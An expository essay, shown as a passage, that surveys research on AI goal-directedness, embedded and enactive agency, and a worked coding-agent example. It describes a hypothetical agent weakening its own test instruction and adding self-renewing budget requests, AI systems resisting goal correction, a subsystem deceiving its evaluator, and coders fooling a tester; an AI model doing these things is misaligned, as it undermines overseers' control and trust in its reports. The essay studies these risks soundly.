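| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| At random, for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle also headed for one balloon and then turned back to another. The agent explanations were strongly favored over the device explanations if they allowed for a change of goal, but if they required a single goal throughout, the device explanations were favored by about a trillion to one.

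The people running the test could choose the triangle's moves themselves, so the odds are about the path, not what produced it. The same is true of one of Orseau and colleagues' informal examples, a network from the Go program AlphaGo that picks strong moves without looking ahead. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its parameters. For a thermostat, a description of its goal and a description of its mechanism are about equally short.

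In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that a system can be well suited to a result by accident, as when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They proposed that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

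The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Setting off to the right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and setting off to the left gets it 30% of the time. The ice then gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and the mouse has time to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will now set off to the left, because it will probably slip to the right, whereas a clockwork mouse will keep setting off to the right.

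This definition excludes some systems that people usually call agents. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would go on switching it on whenever the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its designers passes the test. Similarly, most programs trained by reinforcement learning stop adapting when training ends, so the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. (Enactivists would add that the goal must also serve the system's own continuation, which this test doesn't require.)

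Language-model agents are harder to classify because one can tell them what has changed. If an agent reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may stop using the command without any retraining, and to that extent it passes the test by itself.

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, so they measured how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it has a particular goal. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options, the score is

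$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary agent that chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives an average of −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative.

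This is the same problem as with the chess program described as wanting to lose. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's behaviour is unrelated to cheese, but not whether the mouse likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance, though this would be a mild normative assumption.

The score also depends on what the researcher chooses to measure. A system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. A step towards a goal can also look like a goal itself. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will seem to pursue tomorrow's outcome at least as strongly as next week's.

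### Doing one's best with what one has

Later work turned to language models and tried to separate goals from ability. A model that fails at a task may not be trying, or may not be able to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a model uses:

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of acting at random}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of acting at random}}$$

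In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a typical error of about 10%. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of about 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough that it should reach 18 centimetres but it only reaches 17, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over a random pick.

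To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested each skill separately. For example, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the tower it would build if it always measured that well. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Other tasks asked the models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added.

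No model clearly made full use of its abilities when it had to measure the blocks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output said that it should probably measure each block several times, but it then measured each one once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still didn't make full use of its abilities.

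This method also depends on the normative assumption that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. Everitt and colleagues say so, and note that they measured only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have also trained the models to finish quickly and answer briefly, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing those goals very well. The researchers tested the models in March and April 2025 and left out those trained to reason at length, because they often made up the environment's responses to their actions.

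*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the question of ability by looking inside the model. The researchers used probes, simple programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover the agent's picture of its surroundings and the steps it was planning. They could then compare the agent's moves with that picture. An agent that goes the wrong way because its picture is wrong may still be pursuing its goal, but it would score lower on a test based only on its route.

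### Preferences that fit together

Models may also have goals that nobody put in the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for these by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. To compare $x$ with $y$, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

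$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The chance that the model chooses $x$ is then the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

This worked better for larger models. A model that answered at random would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples. The largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

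A consistent ranking is not enough to count as a goal. The models had to choose, and they may have ranked the outcomes by how good they sound, without this affecting anything else they do. Mazeika and colleagues partly checked this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore predicts more than the answers it came from, but the test only covered what the models say.

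### Errors that don't fit together

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at failures instead. If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time. If it fails differently each time, no single goal explains the failures. They divided each model's error into two parts and defined incoherence as the share that comes from inconsistency:

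$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. Because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Incoherence is then 40% for the small model and 67% for the large one.

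The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

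Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster. The networks seemed to learn where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

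Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. Their evidence is indirect, because we can infer little about a system's goals from wrong answers that change between attempts. A student's wrong answers in a physics exam may vary in the same way, whether or not the student has lasting aims. The study also used tasks with clear right answers, where the researchers saw no important difference between what developers wanted and what they had trained for. The researchers warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, greater ability will reduce its other errors but not the error caused by that objective.

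Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected from statistics. It is little help once an agent has acted on a single answer, for example by sending an email.

### Coherent in one sense and not in another

Mazeika and colleagues found that models become more coherent as they grow, and Hägele and colleagues seemingly found the opposite, but the two studies measured different things. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still fail at a long programming task in a new way each time. The ranking comes from one-letter answers, and Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistency grows with the length of the work. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled repeated answers before fitting the utilities, which removes some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure. Hägele and colleagues' measure of incoherence describes only errors, so a model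 that nearly always succeeds can still have a high incoherence.

Everitt and colleagues found a different kind of shortfall. Their models could identify the goal and measure well, but regularly stopped too soon. This tendency was consistent, and a different goal might explain it.

To find out whether a model's preferences guide what it does, researchers would have to first measure how it ranks outcomes and then check whether that ranking predicts the results of long tasks, including failed ones. Failures that tended towards outcomes the model had ranked highly would be evidence of a goal, but the ranking would matter much less if the failures were unrelated to it.

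### Values as causes

Ammann's more basic objection, in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, is that we infer an agent's values from its behavior and then cite those values to explain the same behavior. Saying that "the agent did X because they have an X-shaped value" may add nothing to the observation that the agent did X. Expected utility theory implies only that a coherent agent behaves as if it had a utility function, but in Ammann's view, people have come to treat the function as something inside the agent.

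The circle is harmless if values inferred from one kind of behaviour predict another kind, as they partly did in the question about paintings. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes that could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. So something in the models corresponds to the ranking. This doesn't show that it causes their choices, which one could test by changing that activity and seeing whether the choices change.

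Ammann suggests that beliefs and values are one kind of thing. An agent has some overall structure, which produces actions when it interacts with an environment. "Belief" and "value" are names for different ways in which the structure and the environment can be related. A belief is like an inventory of a suitcase, which the traveller corrects if it doesn't match the contents. A value is like a packing list. It may be word for word the same as the inventory, but if it doesn't match the contents, the traveller repacks the suitcase.

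If this is right, every change in an agent's beliefs is also a change in its values, though often too small to affect its behaviour. Someone who learns how octopuses solve puzzles may stop wanting to eat them, without deciding to revise their values. Bagiński agrees that beliefs and values are two aspects of the same thing but thinks the distinction is still useful for some purposes, since an experience can change what someone cares about much more than what they expect.

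The proposal makes goals harder to measure, because a ranking may stop being accurate as the agent learns. The triangle that turned back to another balloon looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed for a change of goal. But if the goal can change at every step, any path will fit. Orseau and colleagues avoided this by penalizing explanations for each change, and an account of changing values would need a similar limit.

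How much values change in practice is an empirical question, as Ammann accepts. An agent might reach a set of concepts good enough for everything it will ever meet, but Ammann expects this to be rare.

### Whether capable agents would fix their goals

Bagiński gives the opposing argument at the start of the dialogue: a rational agent has a reason to keep its values as they are. For example, an agent whose goal is to protect a forest would refuse an offer to make it indifferent to forests, because it predicts that it would then let loggers in, which is a bad result by its present goal. The same reasoning works for almost any goal, so we should expect capable agents with very different goals to protect the goals they have.

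Bagiński allows for exceptions. Two agents with conflicting goals might each shift their goals slightly towards the other's if they would lose less that way than by fighting. An ontological crisis may also force an agent to restate its goal.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the lower it rated reversals of its strongest preferences. The researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The low ratings may also just reflect that a future in which the model prefers something terrible sounds bad.

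Ammann finds the argument somewhat persuasive, but thinks reason is only one of the things that shape an agent, along with its history and whatever it needs to exist as a distinct thing over time. Ammann also says a real agent can't choose whether to keep its values fixed.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Even if an agent has a motive to preserve its goal, as Bagiński argues, it may not be able to. It would have to know what its goal implies about things it has never encountered, and ensure that its later self agrees. This is the problem of robust delegation, which nobody has solved for embedded agents. Ammann gives a reason to expect values to drift, but this is compatible with agents opposing changes they can foresee. An AI system might therefore resist its developers' attempts to correct its goal, because it can recognise those, while the goal slowly changes in ways that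 neither it nor they notice.

The motive also depends on having a stable goal. Hägele and colleagues point out that almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to do this unless someone works hard to make them. Developers do work hard at it, because they train agents to finish long tasks, and an agent that loses track of its task halfway through won't finish it.

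If values are going to change anyway, we need to know which changes are acceptable. Ammann thinks the answer involves self-determination. She is sceptical of judging a change by whether the new values are good, because there is no neutral standard for that. Parenting is a difficult case, since a strict rule against shaping someone else's values would forbid most of it. Ammann also warns against preventing changes that people have a right to make. An AI system could prevent such changes without trying to influence a person's values, if it kept serving preferences it had inferred from their behaviour years ago.

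## Where the four concepts overlap and where they conflict

Whether a system can keep its goal fixed depends partly on what kind of agent it is. Nothing on a chessboard can change a chess program's goal, but an agent that can edit its own instructions might change its goal by accident. Both are bounded because they have limited computing time, but only the agent that can edit its instructions is embedded. The table compares six systems on all four concepts.

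| | Bounded? | Embedded? | Enactive? | Nested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No. It has unlimited computation. | No. Nothing in the world can change its program. | No. Its reward comes from outside, and it has nothing to maintain. | No. It is one formula with no agents inside. |
| Chess program on a clock | Yes. It has to move before its time runs out. | No. It models and acts on the board, and its computer isn't on the board. | No. A lost game does it no harm. | No. Its search routine has no goal apart from the program's. |
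| Thermostat | Yes, trivially. It can make only one comparison. | Partly. It is in the room it heats but has no model of the room. | No. Its owner chooses the target and repairs it. | No. Neither the sensor nor the switch is an agent. |
| Bacterium | Yes. It can compare the sugar around it only with the sugar a moment ago. | Yes, though its model is very crude. The water it swims in can feed it or kill it. | Yes. It rebuilds itself and swims towards what it needs. | No. Its molecules have no goals. |
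| Ant colony | Yes. No ant knows the state of the whole nest. | Yes. Its nest is part of the ground it forages on. | Probably. It raises new ants and defends the nest. | Disputed. It may not help to treat a single ant as an agent. |
| Language-model agent | Yes. It has a limited number of tokens. | Yes, if it can edit the files that hold its memory. | No. People supply its goal, its power and its repairs. | Sometimes. It may start other agents to help it. |

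No two columns are the same. The chess program is bounded but not embedded, the language-model agent is embedded but not enactive, and the bacterium is enactive but not nested.

The thermostat is the hardest to place. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, point out that broad definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. They prefer to separate systems that produce and maintain themselves, at present arguably only organisms, from AI systems that only appear to act on their own. This amounts to using only the enactive column. It leaves out the fact that the language-model agent, unlike the chess program, can damage its own memory.

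### Which concepts imply which

An embedded agent has to be bounded, because it can use only part of its world's matter and energy for thinking. Demski and Garrabrant add that a complete model of its world would have to contain a self-model as big as the agent itself. But this limit depends on physics and isn't part of the definition of an embedded agent. With a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that lets ideal agents reason about one another, an agent can belong to the world it reasons about and still have unlimited computation, though nobody could build such an agent.

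A bounded agent need not be embedded. The chess program would still have limited time to choose its moves if it ran in a sealed box that its opponent could never touch.

An enactive agent rebuilds itself from what it finds around it, so it has to be physically embedded and therefore bounded. But an embedded agent need not be enactive. For example, a language-model agent can edit its own memory without doing anything to keep itself running.

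Nested agency implies none of the others. In Harsanyi's theorem about groups, the members are idealised agents and so is the group they form.

Limited computation can help agents cooperate, though. The two robots do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, but each gets most by refusing alone. Suppose they aren't copies of each other and know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, each does better by refusing, because the other can't retaliate later. Since both will refuse in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. For players with unlimited computation, refusing every time is therefore the only equilibrium. Limited memory can change this. In the simplest case, a player that can't count to 100 can't plan to switch to refusing in the last round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of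 Neyman's about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If the number of states each machine can be in is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round.

### Embedded or enactive

In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, Ammann lists embedded and enactive agency side by side without saying how they differ. Both start from the criticism that theorists have put the agent outside its world, but they keep different amounts of the standard picture of an agent. Emmy, the embedded agent, still has a model of the world and a goal. The open questions are how the model can fit in her head and how she can keep the goal while trying to improve herself.

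Enactivists question whether an agent needs a model of a ready-made world or someone to give it a goal, since in their view a bacterium needs neither.

*Questioning Computationalism* includes a thought experiment that helps to separate the two, and credits it to Sahil, who doubts that minds can be understood purely as computations. Someone lying in bed adjusts the blankets and the window to stay comfortable. Without their knowledge, an alien scans them and their surroundings and runs a perfect simulation on a computer that will fail if it overheats. The simulated person keeps adjusting simulated blankets and does nothing to cool the computer. Sahil concludes that software loses the connection between what a mind cares about and what keeps it going, and expects language models to be poor at defending themselves for the same reason.

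The author replies that one could just tell the simulated person about the computer. The same kind of fix would work for Emmy, whose model of the world lacks an important fact. The reply seems right about this person, who already wants to live and now knows what that requires. But the person's wish to live came from having a body that needed looking after. Learning the temperature of its data centre doesn't give a language model a reason to care about it. Embedded agents in general face the problem of knowing what they depend on, while enactivists also want to explain why it matters to the agent.

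The essay then presents an imagined debate about what "embedded" means. One speaker says that a brain is "richly embedded in the world", and the other answers that a computer is too. The first objects that engineers carefully insulate hardware from its surroundings so that software can be written without accounting for them. A brain, by contrast, interacts with the rest of the body at every scale. Late in life, Dennett made a related comparison. He said that a chip supplies power to every transistor, however useful it has been, while a neuron's energy supply may depend on the work it does.

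By Demski and Garrabrant's definition, the computer is embedded despite the insulation, since a spilled drink can still stop it from working. The insulation matters more to an enactivist, because it usually lets the software carry on without doing anything about the state of the machine.

The two kinds of agent should also respond differently to an offer to replace them with a more capable agent that has exactly the same goal. If Emmy could confirm that the replacement fit this description, she should accept, because it would be more likely to achieve her goal. An agent whose basic goal is to maintain itself has a reason to refuse.

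### A designer outside the agent

Bounded optimality leaves the search for the best program to a designer. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment". Leaving the search to a designer works well for their mail sorter, because its designers live in the same universe as the sorter but aren't part of the sorter, so they can test ten programs and install the best.

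Orseau and Ring model an agent as unprotected bits on a tape, but they still define its intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer who chooses from outside which agent to put there. Demski and Garrabrant object that an embedded agent can't take this position towards itself, because it can't step outside the universe "to think about how to think".

The objection applies to bounded optimality when an agent rewrites its own program. Suppose the mail sorter can redesign itself between letters. The definition still makes sense, because there is still a best program for the machine, which includes the best way of redesigning itself. But the sorter can't find this program by comparing all the candidates, because letters pile up while it compares them. The definition also assumes a fixed machine. If the sorter could order a faster processor, its choices would affect which programs it could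 run.

An outsider can therefore use bounded optimality to judge an embedded agent, but the agent can't use it to decide what to do. Demski and Garrabrant don't object to theories that describe something too slow to run, and compare themselves to a computer scientist who studies an impractical model because it explains something about practical programs. But they argue that Emmy's problems differ in kind from AIXI's, and that an approximation to AIXI that needs less compute wouldn't solve them.

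### Inner agents as a fault or as normal

Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with two parts. One forms beliefs, and the other acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, the easiest way for it to get a good report may be to deceive the other part. A designer shouldn't rely on the parts staying evenly matched. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant advise aiming for a unified system whose parts don't work against each other.

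Kulveit thinks it is normal for an agent's parts to have different aims. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he suggests that training might leave an AI with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and that the AI's character might change as they interact. He sees something similar in people. Some suppress most of their motives, which he calls "internal dictatorship". He instead tries to reach an arrangement in which his different desires can trust the whole. He wants a theory precise enough to express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents.

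The two positions overlap, since Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent may have to divide a task among parts with their own subgoals, and Kulveit doesn't claim that every inner agent is desirable. But they might judge the same system differently. Suppose a model's helpful part and its cautious part disagree about a chemistry question, and the model gives a partial answer that neither part would have chosen. Someone who wants a unified system could see this as evidence that the model has no single goal. Kulveit could see it as a fair compromise, provided both parts had some say in it.

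One would need evidence that the model has such parts before arguing about which is right. Lee and colleagues proved that one can divide a model's behaviour among imaginary subagents in endless ways, so the partial answer alone isn't enough evidence.

### When a group is an agent in its own right

Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps predict its behavior. Enactivists hold that whether a group is an agent must not depend on anyone trying to predict it. In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) apply to groups the three conditions from *Defining Agency*, which require an agent to be an individual, to be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, and to have its own norms.

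Agents and groups can be related in three ways. In a multi-agent system, the members are agents but the group isn't. In a multi-system agent, the whole is an agent but its parts aren't. In a true collective agent, or "multi-agent agent", both the whole and its parts are agents.

Engineers call groups of programs "multi-agent systems", but by the enactive definition, usually neither the programs nor the group are agents, because people decide where each begins and ends and what it is for. Stapleton and Froese think engineers might one day get programs to interact so that the group maintains itself. The result would be a multi-system agent, meaning a single agent made up of programs that are still tools.

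In 1987 Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds will flock if each follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the others' velocity and stay near the centre of the group. Stapleton and Froese think a flock might count as an individual, because it forms whether or not anyone is watching, and probably counts as the source of its own movement. But it doesn't seem to have norms. A flock exists whenever the birds follow the rules, and only then, so it can't partly fail and correct itself, as a hungry bacterium can. This argument depends on the simulation. Real birds may follow more flexible rules, and a flock scattered by a hawk does look partly broken. Stapleton and Froese would need to show that it regroups only for the sake of the birds.

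A group can also gain new abilities without becoming an agent. Stapleton and Froese describe a model of two robots, each with a single artificial neuron. A neuron of this kind can't oscillate alone, but when the robots interacted, their neurons oscillated and even behaved chaotically. Neither robot's activity could be understood without the other's, but the pair's behaviour did nothing to maintain the pair.

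There is a stronger case that an ant colony has norms. Its members are so specialised that they can't survive alone, and they use chemical markers to tell who belongs. They respond to the food supply, the temperature of the nest and intruders in ways that keep the colony within the range it needs to survive. Some guard the entrances and die defending them. The ants are agents too, so the colony may be a true collective agent. Stapleton and Froese hesitate to call it one because the ants coordinate their behaviour but aren't physically joined. A colony moves to a new nest only because every ant goes there.

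The cells of an animal's body are physically joined, and each produces itself much as a bacterium does. But the body restricts what they do and can even make some of them kill themselves, which goes against the most basic norm of a living thing. The body may therefore take over so much of the cells' agency that they no longer count as agents, in which case the body would be a multi-system agent.

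Stapleton and Froese also give a reason to think that a cell inside a body may still be an agent. A liver cell deals with its immediate surroundings, not with the body as a whole. Those surroundings leave it fewer options than a pond would leave a bacterium, but it still has some. Stapleton and Froese don't reach a firm answer, but they suggest that the more control a whole has over its parts, the less agency the parts are likely to keep. A flock may be too loose to be an agent, a body may be so tightly organised that its cells are not agents, and an ant colony is somewhere in between.

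Levin holds that healthy cells belong to a larger self with larger goals, and that a cancer cell goes back to being a smaller self. Stapleton and Froese might say that the same cell has regained some agency that the body had taken from it. The two accounts are compatible, because Levin measures how far a system's goals reach, whereas Stapleton and Froese ask whose norms its behaviour serves.

Stapleton and Froese see the same trade-off in human societies. A country can outlast its founders, deal with other countries and have its own norms, and a court may treat an institution as an individual. But citizens keep much more independence than cells do. Stapleton and Froese consider this fortunate, because making a society more like an organism would significantly reduce personal freedom. Kulveit wants his mathematical theory to cover cases like this.

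These judgements are matters of degree and depend on the timescale. A lizard that plays dead until a cat loses interest has stopped acting for a while, but it is still an agent. A climbing plant looks passive until someone speeds up a film of it. Similarly, a group might be a collective agent over a year even if its members seem to do everything on any one afternoon.

### People together with machines

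A group could also include machines. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) argues that a person and a device can together meet the enactive conditions, even though the device isn't alive. Suppose someone uses a phone to find their way through a city. Each turn they take changes the map on the screen, which affects their next turn. Tomczyk holds that the person and the phone form one system that sets its own boundary and pursues something it values. The person supplies the values, but the processes that serve them are spread across the whole system.

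Whether something counts as an agent depends on which system one examines. *Defining Agency* doesn't count a kitten being warmed by its mother as an agent in that interaction, because the mother does the work. Fred Cummins pointed out that if one treats the mother and kitten as a single system, the source of the movement is inside it. Tomczyk accepts that observers may choose which system to examine, which fits the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, but adds that they must then examine how that system works.

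Tomczyk's standard seems too easy to meet, because if one living part is enough, a person with an umbrella might also qualify. Under the enactive definition, a process belongs to the agent only if it depends on at least one other process in the network and helps sustain at least one other. A phone depends on its owner to charge it, but the owner would survive without the phone. A pacemaker is a better candidate, because it depends on its owner to have it maintained and it keeps the owner's heart beating.

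Tomczyk makes a similar case for groups of people. John Mingers had objected that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that a group's real components are its communications, each of which leads to others. Mingers replied that people still have to produce those communications. Tomczyk concludes that a group can be an agent without being alive, but only because its living members give it norms and a source of activity.

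Tomczyk sets aside the question of whether a wholly artificial system could be an agent. But the argument suggests that a programmer and a coding assistant together may be a better candidate for agency than the assistant alone, at least if the programmer's way of working has come to depend on the assistant. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, likewise reject the assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual.

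### One coding agent, described four ways

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The agent has a budget of a million tokens. It can edit the file that contains its own instructions and start helper agents that draw on the same budget.

| | Its goal | Its boundary | The failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | To fix the fault without wasting tokens | The model and the program that runs it. The budget is a limit from outside. | It misjudges how much thinking the job needs. |
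| Embedded | Whatever its instruction file says, including its own edits | Unclear. The file is part of the agent and also something it works on. | It changes its goal while trying to improve its methods. |
| Enactive | None of its own. It has only the company's goal. | Whatever it produces and maintains, which at first is almost nothing | It starts acting to keep itself running. |
| Nested | One for the team and one for each helper | One around the team and one around each helper | Every helper finishes its part, but the billing program still fails. |

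Russell and Subramanian prove two rules for budgeting time when an agent has to choose a single method. When time reduces the value of a result at a fixed rate, the best method is the one whose result is worth the most after that reduction. For example, if a fix is worth $10 to the company and 100,000 tokens cost $1, a method that produces the fix with 100,000 tokens has a net value of $9. When there is only a deadline, the best method is the highest-quality one that finishes before it.

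| Method | Tokens | Chance of fixing the fault | Value after paying for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error message and guess | 20,000 | 50% | $4.80 |
| Trace the program step by step | 100,000 | 80% | $7.00 |
| Rewrite the whole module | 600,000 | 90% | $3.00 |

The agent should trace the program if the company pays for each token, but rewrite the module if the company has already paid for all million tokens and can't use the rest elsewhere. Someone who sees the agent rewriting a whole module to fix a small fault can't tell whether this is a mistake without knowing how the company pays.

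The agent's instruction file requires it to run every test before finishing. This takes 200,000 tokens, so the agent changes the instruction to "run the tests for the files you changed". It may have meant only to save tokens, but a change in one file can cause a failure in another, and the agent will treat the new line as an order the next time it runs. By improving its methods, the agent has also changed what it counts as a finished job.

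**Keeping itself going.** Suppose the agent adds an instruction to request more budget at the end of every job, and the company's system approves these requests automatically. The instruction keeps the agent running, and the agent keeps the instruction in the file. This is a small step towards the kind of loop enactivists look for, although it isn't precarious, because the file wouldn't decay if the agent stopped. Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* argues that self-maintaining agency of a biological kind could emerge in digital systems that aren't highly intelligent, and that this is a nearer threat than superintelligence. A more ordinary explanation for the requests is that the agent only wants the tokens for its work. The company could test this by giving it no more jobs. If it still tried to get tokens, this explanation would be less convincing.

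The agent asks one helper to speed up the billing program and another to correct the tax calculation. Each does what it was asked, but the faster version uses an old copy of the tax rates. Whether the system has met its goal depends on whether we judge the helpers individually or as a team. *A Phylogeny of Agents* makes the same point about a fully automated firm, which can count as aligned under one description of its agency and misaligned under another.

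The remedies for these failures often conflict. The company could let the agent improve its own instructions to save tokens, or lock the file to protect the goal. It might try to lock the goals and leave the methods open, but the change to the tests shows that goals and methods are hard to separate.

Deciding what to tell the helpers raises a similar problem. Demski and Garrabrant want each part to pursue its subgoal in light of the main goal, which suggests giving every helper the full specification. If the specification is 10,000 tokens long, having 20 helpers read it once each uses a fifth of the budget. A designer mainly concerned with saving tokens would give each helper only the paragraph it needs.

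Designers who expect a group to contain conflicting aims might make one helper a tester that looks for faults and can block a release. In the sepsis experiments, making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety helped. Designers who want a unified system would worry about how the coders respond to the tester, because a coder that wants approval might learn to convince the tester that the program works without making it work. This is more likely if the coder uses a stronger model than the tester, but giving the tester an equally strong model would use up the budget faster.

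A company that wants to prevent self-maintenance could have a person approve each new budget and delete the agent's notes after every job, but those notes might have saved tokens on the next job.

If the agent's fix makes the bills wrong, the company can test several possible explanations separately. The file's history shows whether the agent changed its instructions. Running the job again with the original instructions and twice the budget shows whether the agent had too few tokens, and giving the job to a single agent shows whether the trouble came from dividing the work. It makes sense to check the file first, because a company that only doubled the budget might get a working fix and leave the altered instruction in place for the next job.
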